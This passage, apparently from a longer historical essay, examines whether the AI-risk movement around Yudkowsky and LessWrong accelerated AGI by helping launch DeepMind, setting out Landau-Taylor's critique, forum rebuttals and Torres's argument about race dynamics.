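Unlike most people in the movement, Landau-Taylor does not think that slower AGI development would be safer. He thinks that delay helps only if governments and companies become better able to deal with AGI in the meantime, and that American institutions have been getting worse. If AGI were coming soon, he would prefer to have it before they decline further. He accuses the movement of failing by its own standards, but he does not regret that DeepMind exists.

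Commenters in the LessWrong thread *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* answered that he had misunderstood what the time was for. Most people they knew wanted it for technical research on alignment, the problem of giving a machine goals that are good for people. Governments may improve or decay, but technical knowledge tends to accumulate, so every extra year is worth something. But the knowledge has to accumulate fast enough, and one commenter in the thread had become pessimistic about solving the open problems even with another hundred years of work.

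If the sceptic in the 2023 discussion was right about cheap hardware, AI progress without DeepMind and its successors would have started later and then moved much faster, leaving people less time to see weak systems go wrong before they faced strong ones. He also expected people in that world to care even less about safety, and he was not confident that a few extra years would have outweighed these drawbacks.

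Several participants also weighed the movement's safety work against the lost time. One said that without LessWrong, people would have put about a hundred times less direct effort into the problem, and that he would not obviously trade the forum's whole history for five more years. This is a stronger defense of the movement as a whole than of DeepMind's first investment, because the essays and the forum would have existed even if Thiel had never met Hassabis.

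#### Better founders than the alternatives

The reply most relevant to DeepMind is that somebody was going to build AGI, and that Hassabis and Legg were better than the people who would otherwise have led the field. One forum commenter had expected AGI to come from finance, or from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook that gave no thought to the danger. He considered it a clear win that DeepMind and OpenAI were leading instead, and credited Yudkowsky with the change.

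There is some truth in this. Unlike the founders of Google Brain, Legg had written about the risk of extinction before he co-founded DeepMind. DeepMind had safety researchers when most of the field thought the subject absurd, and its founders asked Google for an ethics and safety board as part of the sale.

But Google, one of the companies that the commenter had feared, bought DeepMind after little more than three years. From then on, the founders' views mattered only as far as Google allowed, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a later LessWrong exchange. He thought Hassabis understood the problem better than many, and he had an even higher opinion of Legg. But he was not sure that Hassabis could stop Google's chief executive from making an AGI more powerful if Hassabis thought that was a bad idea, and he did not have the impression that Legg was in charge. He added that DeepMind had hired many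 researchers who would protest if it published less.

Torres points out that this reply also gives anyone who believes that AGI is inevitable, and that they are more careful than their rivals, a reason to build it themselves. DeepMind's founders could reason this way, as could OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and each new careful group gave the others another competitor to worry about. Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be made captain. The comparison is unfair to DeepMind, which had no careful rival to race against, but fairer to the groups that followed.

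#### What the movement could have foreseen

Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leading Rationalists, one of them the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, why they wanted to make more people aware of AGI when this might inspire some of those people to build it. Both knew the objection and agreed that they might make things worse. As he remembers it, neither gave a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the harm, or seemed very interested in the question.

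This is one man's memory of a conversation twelve years earlier, and he was writing to show that he had been right. The conversation also took place two years after DeepMind's first investment, so it cannot show what anyone foresaw in 2010. But the danger was already known by the time of the conversation, since a reader of *Fight Aging!* had raised it in 2006 and Legg in 2011.

In 2010, however, the Institute did not want everyone to stop developing AI. In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky said it existed because somebody had to build a friendly AI: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." He later wrote that he had never hidden that he would develop the forerunners of AGI in competition with companies like DeepMind if he could, though this looked less hopeful in 2020 than in 2010. So introducing an AGI founder to an investor in 2010 did not contradict his principles as obviously as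 it would today, when he wants governments to shut down the largest computing centres.

People now often repeat that Yudkowsky has admitted to making things worse. Landau-Taylor writes that leading figures in the movement regret their part in launching the AI companies, but he names nobody. A forum commenter attributed the admission to Yudkowsky. The person who replied only vaguely remembered something like it, and thought of another post in which Yudkowsky blamed Musk for ending a period of cooperation. If that memory is right, Yudkowsky saw the start of OpenAI in 2015, not the funding of DeepMind, as the turning point.

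In a 2025 LessWrong exchange about the Institute's old plans, one commenter distinguished its attempt to build a friendly AI from its efforts to make people take superintelligence seriously. He doubted that the attempt had sped anything up, because he guessed that Hassabis had expected the Institute to fail and so had not started DeepMind to beat it. He thought the publicity had probably brought AGI closer but had also helped create the field of alignment. He was inclined to defend the publicity because he believed people should be told when their lives are at risk.

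That defence covers Yudkowsky's essays and talks, but not introducing an AGI founder to a venture capitalist, because the introduction was not a warning. Yudkowsky has given no known account of why he made it, if he did, and he may have thought of it as just good manners at a party.
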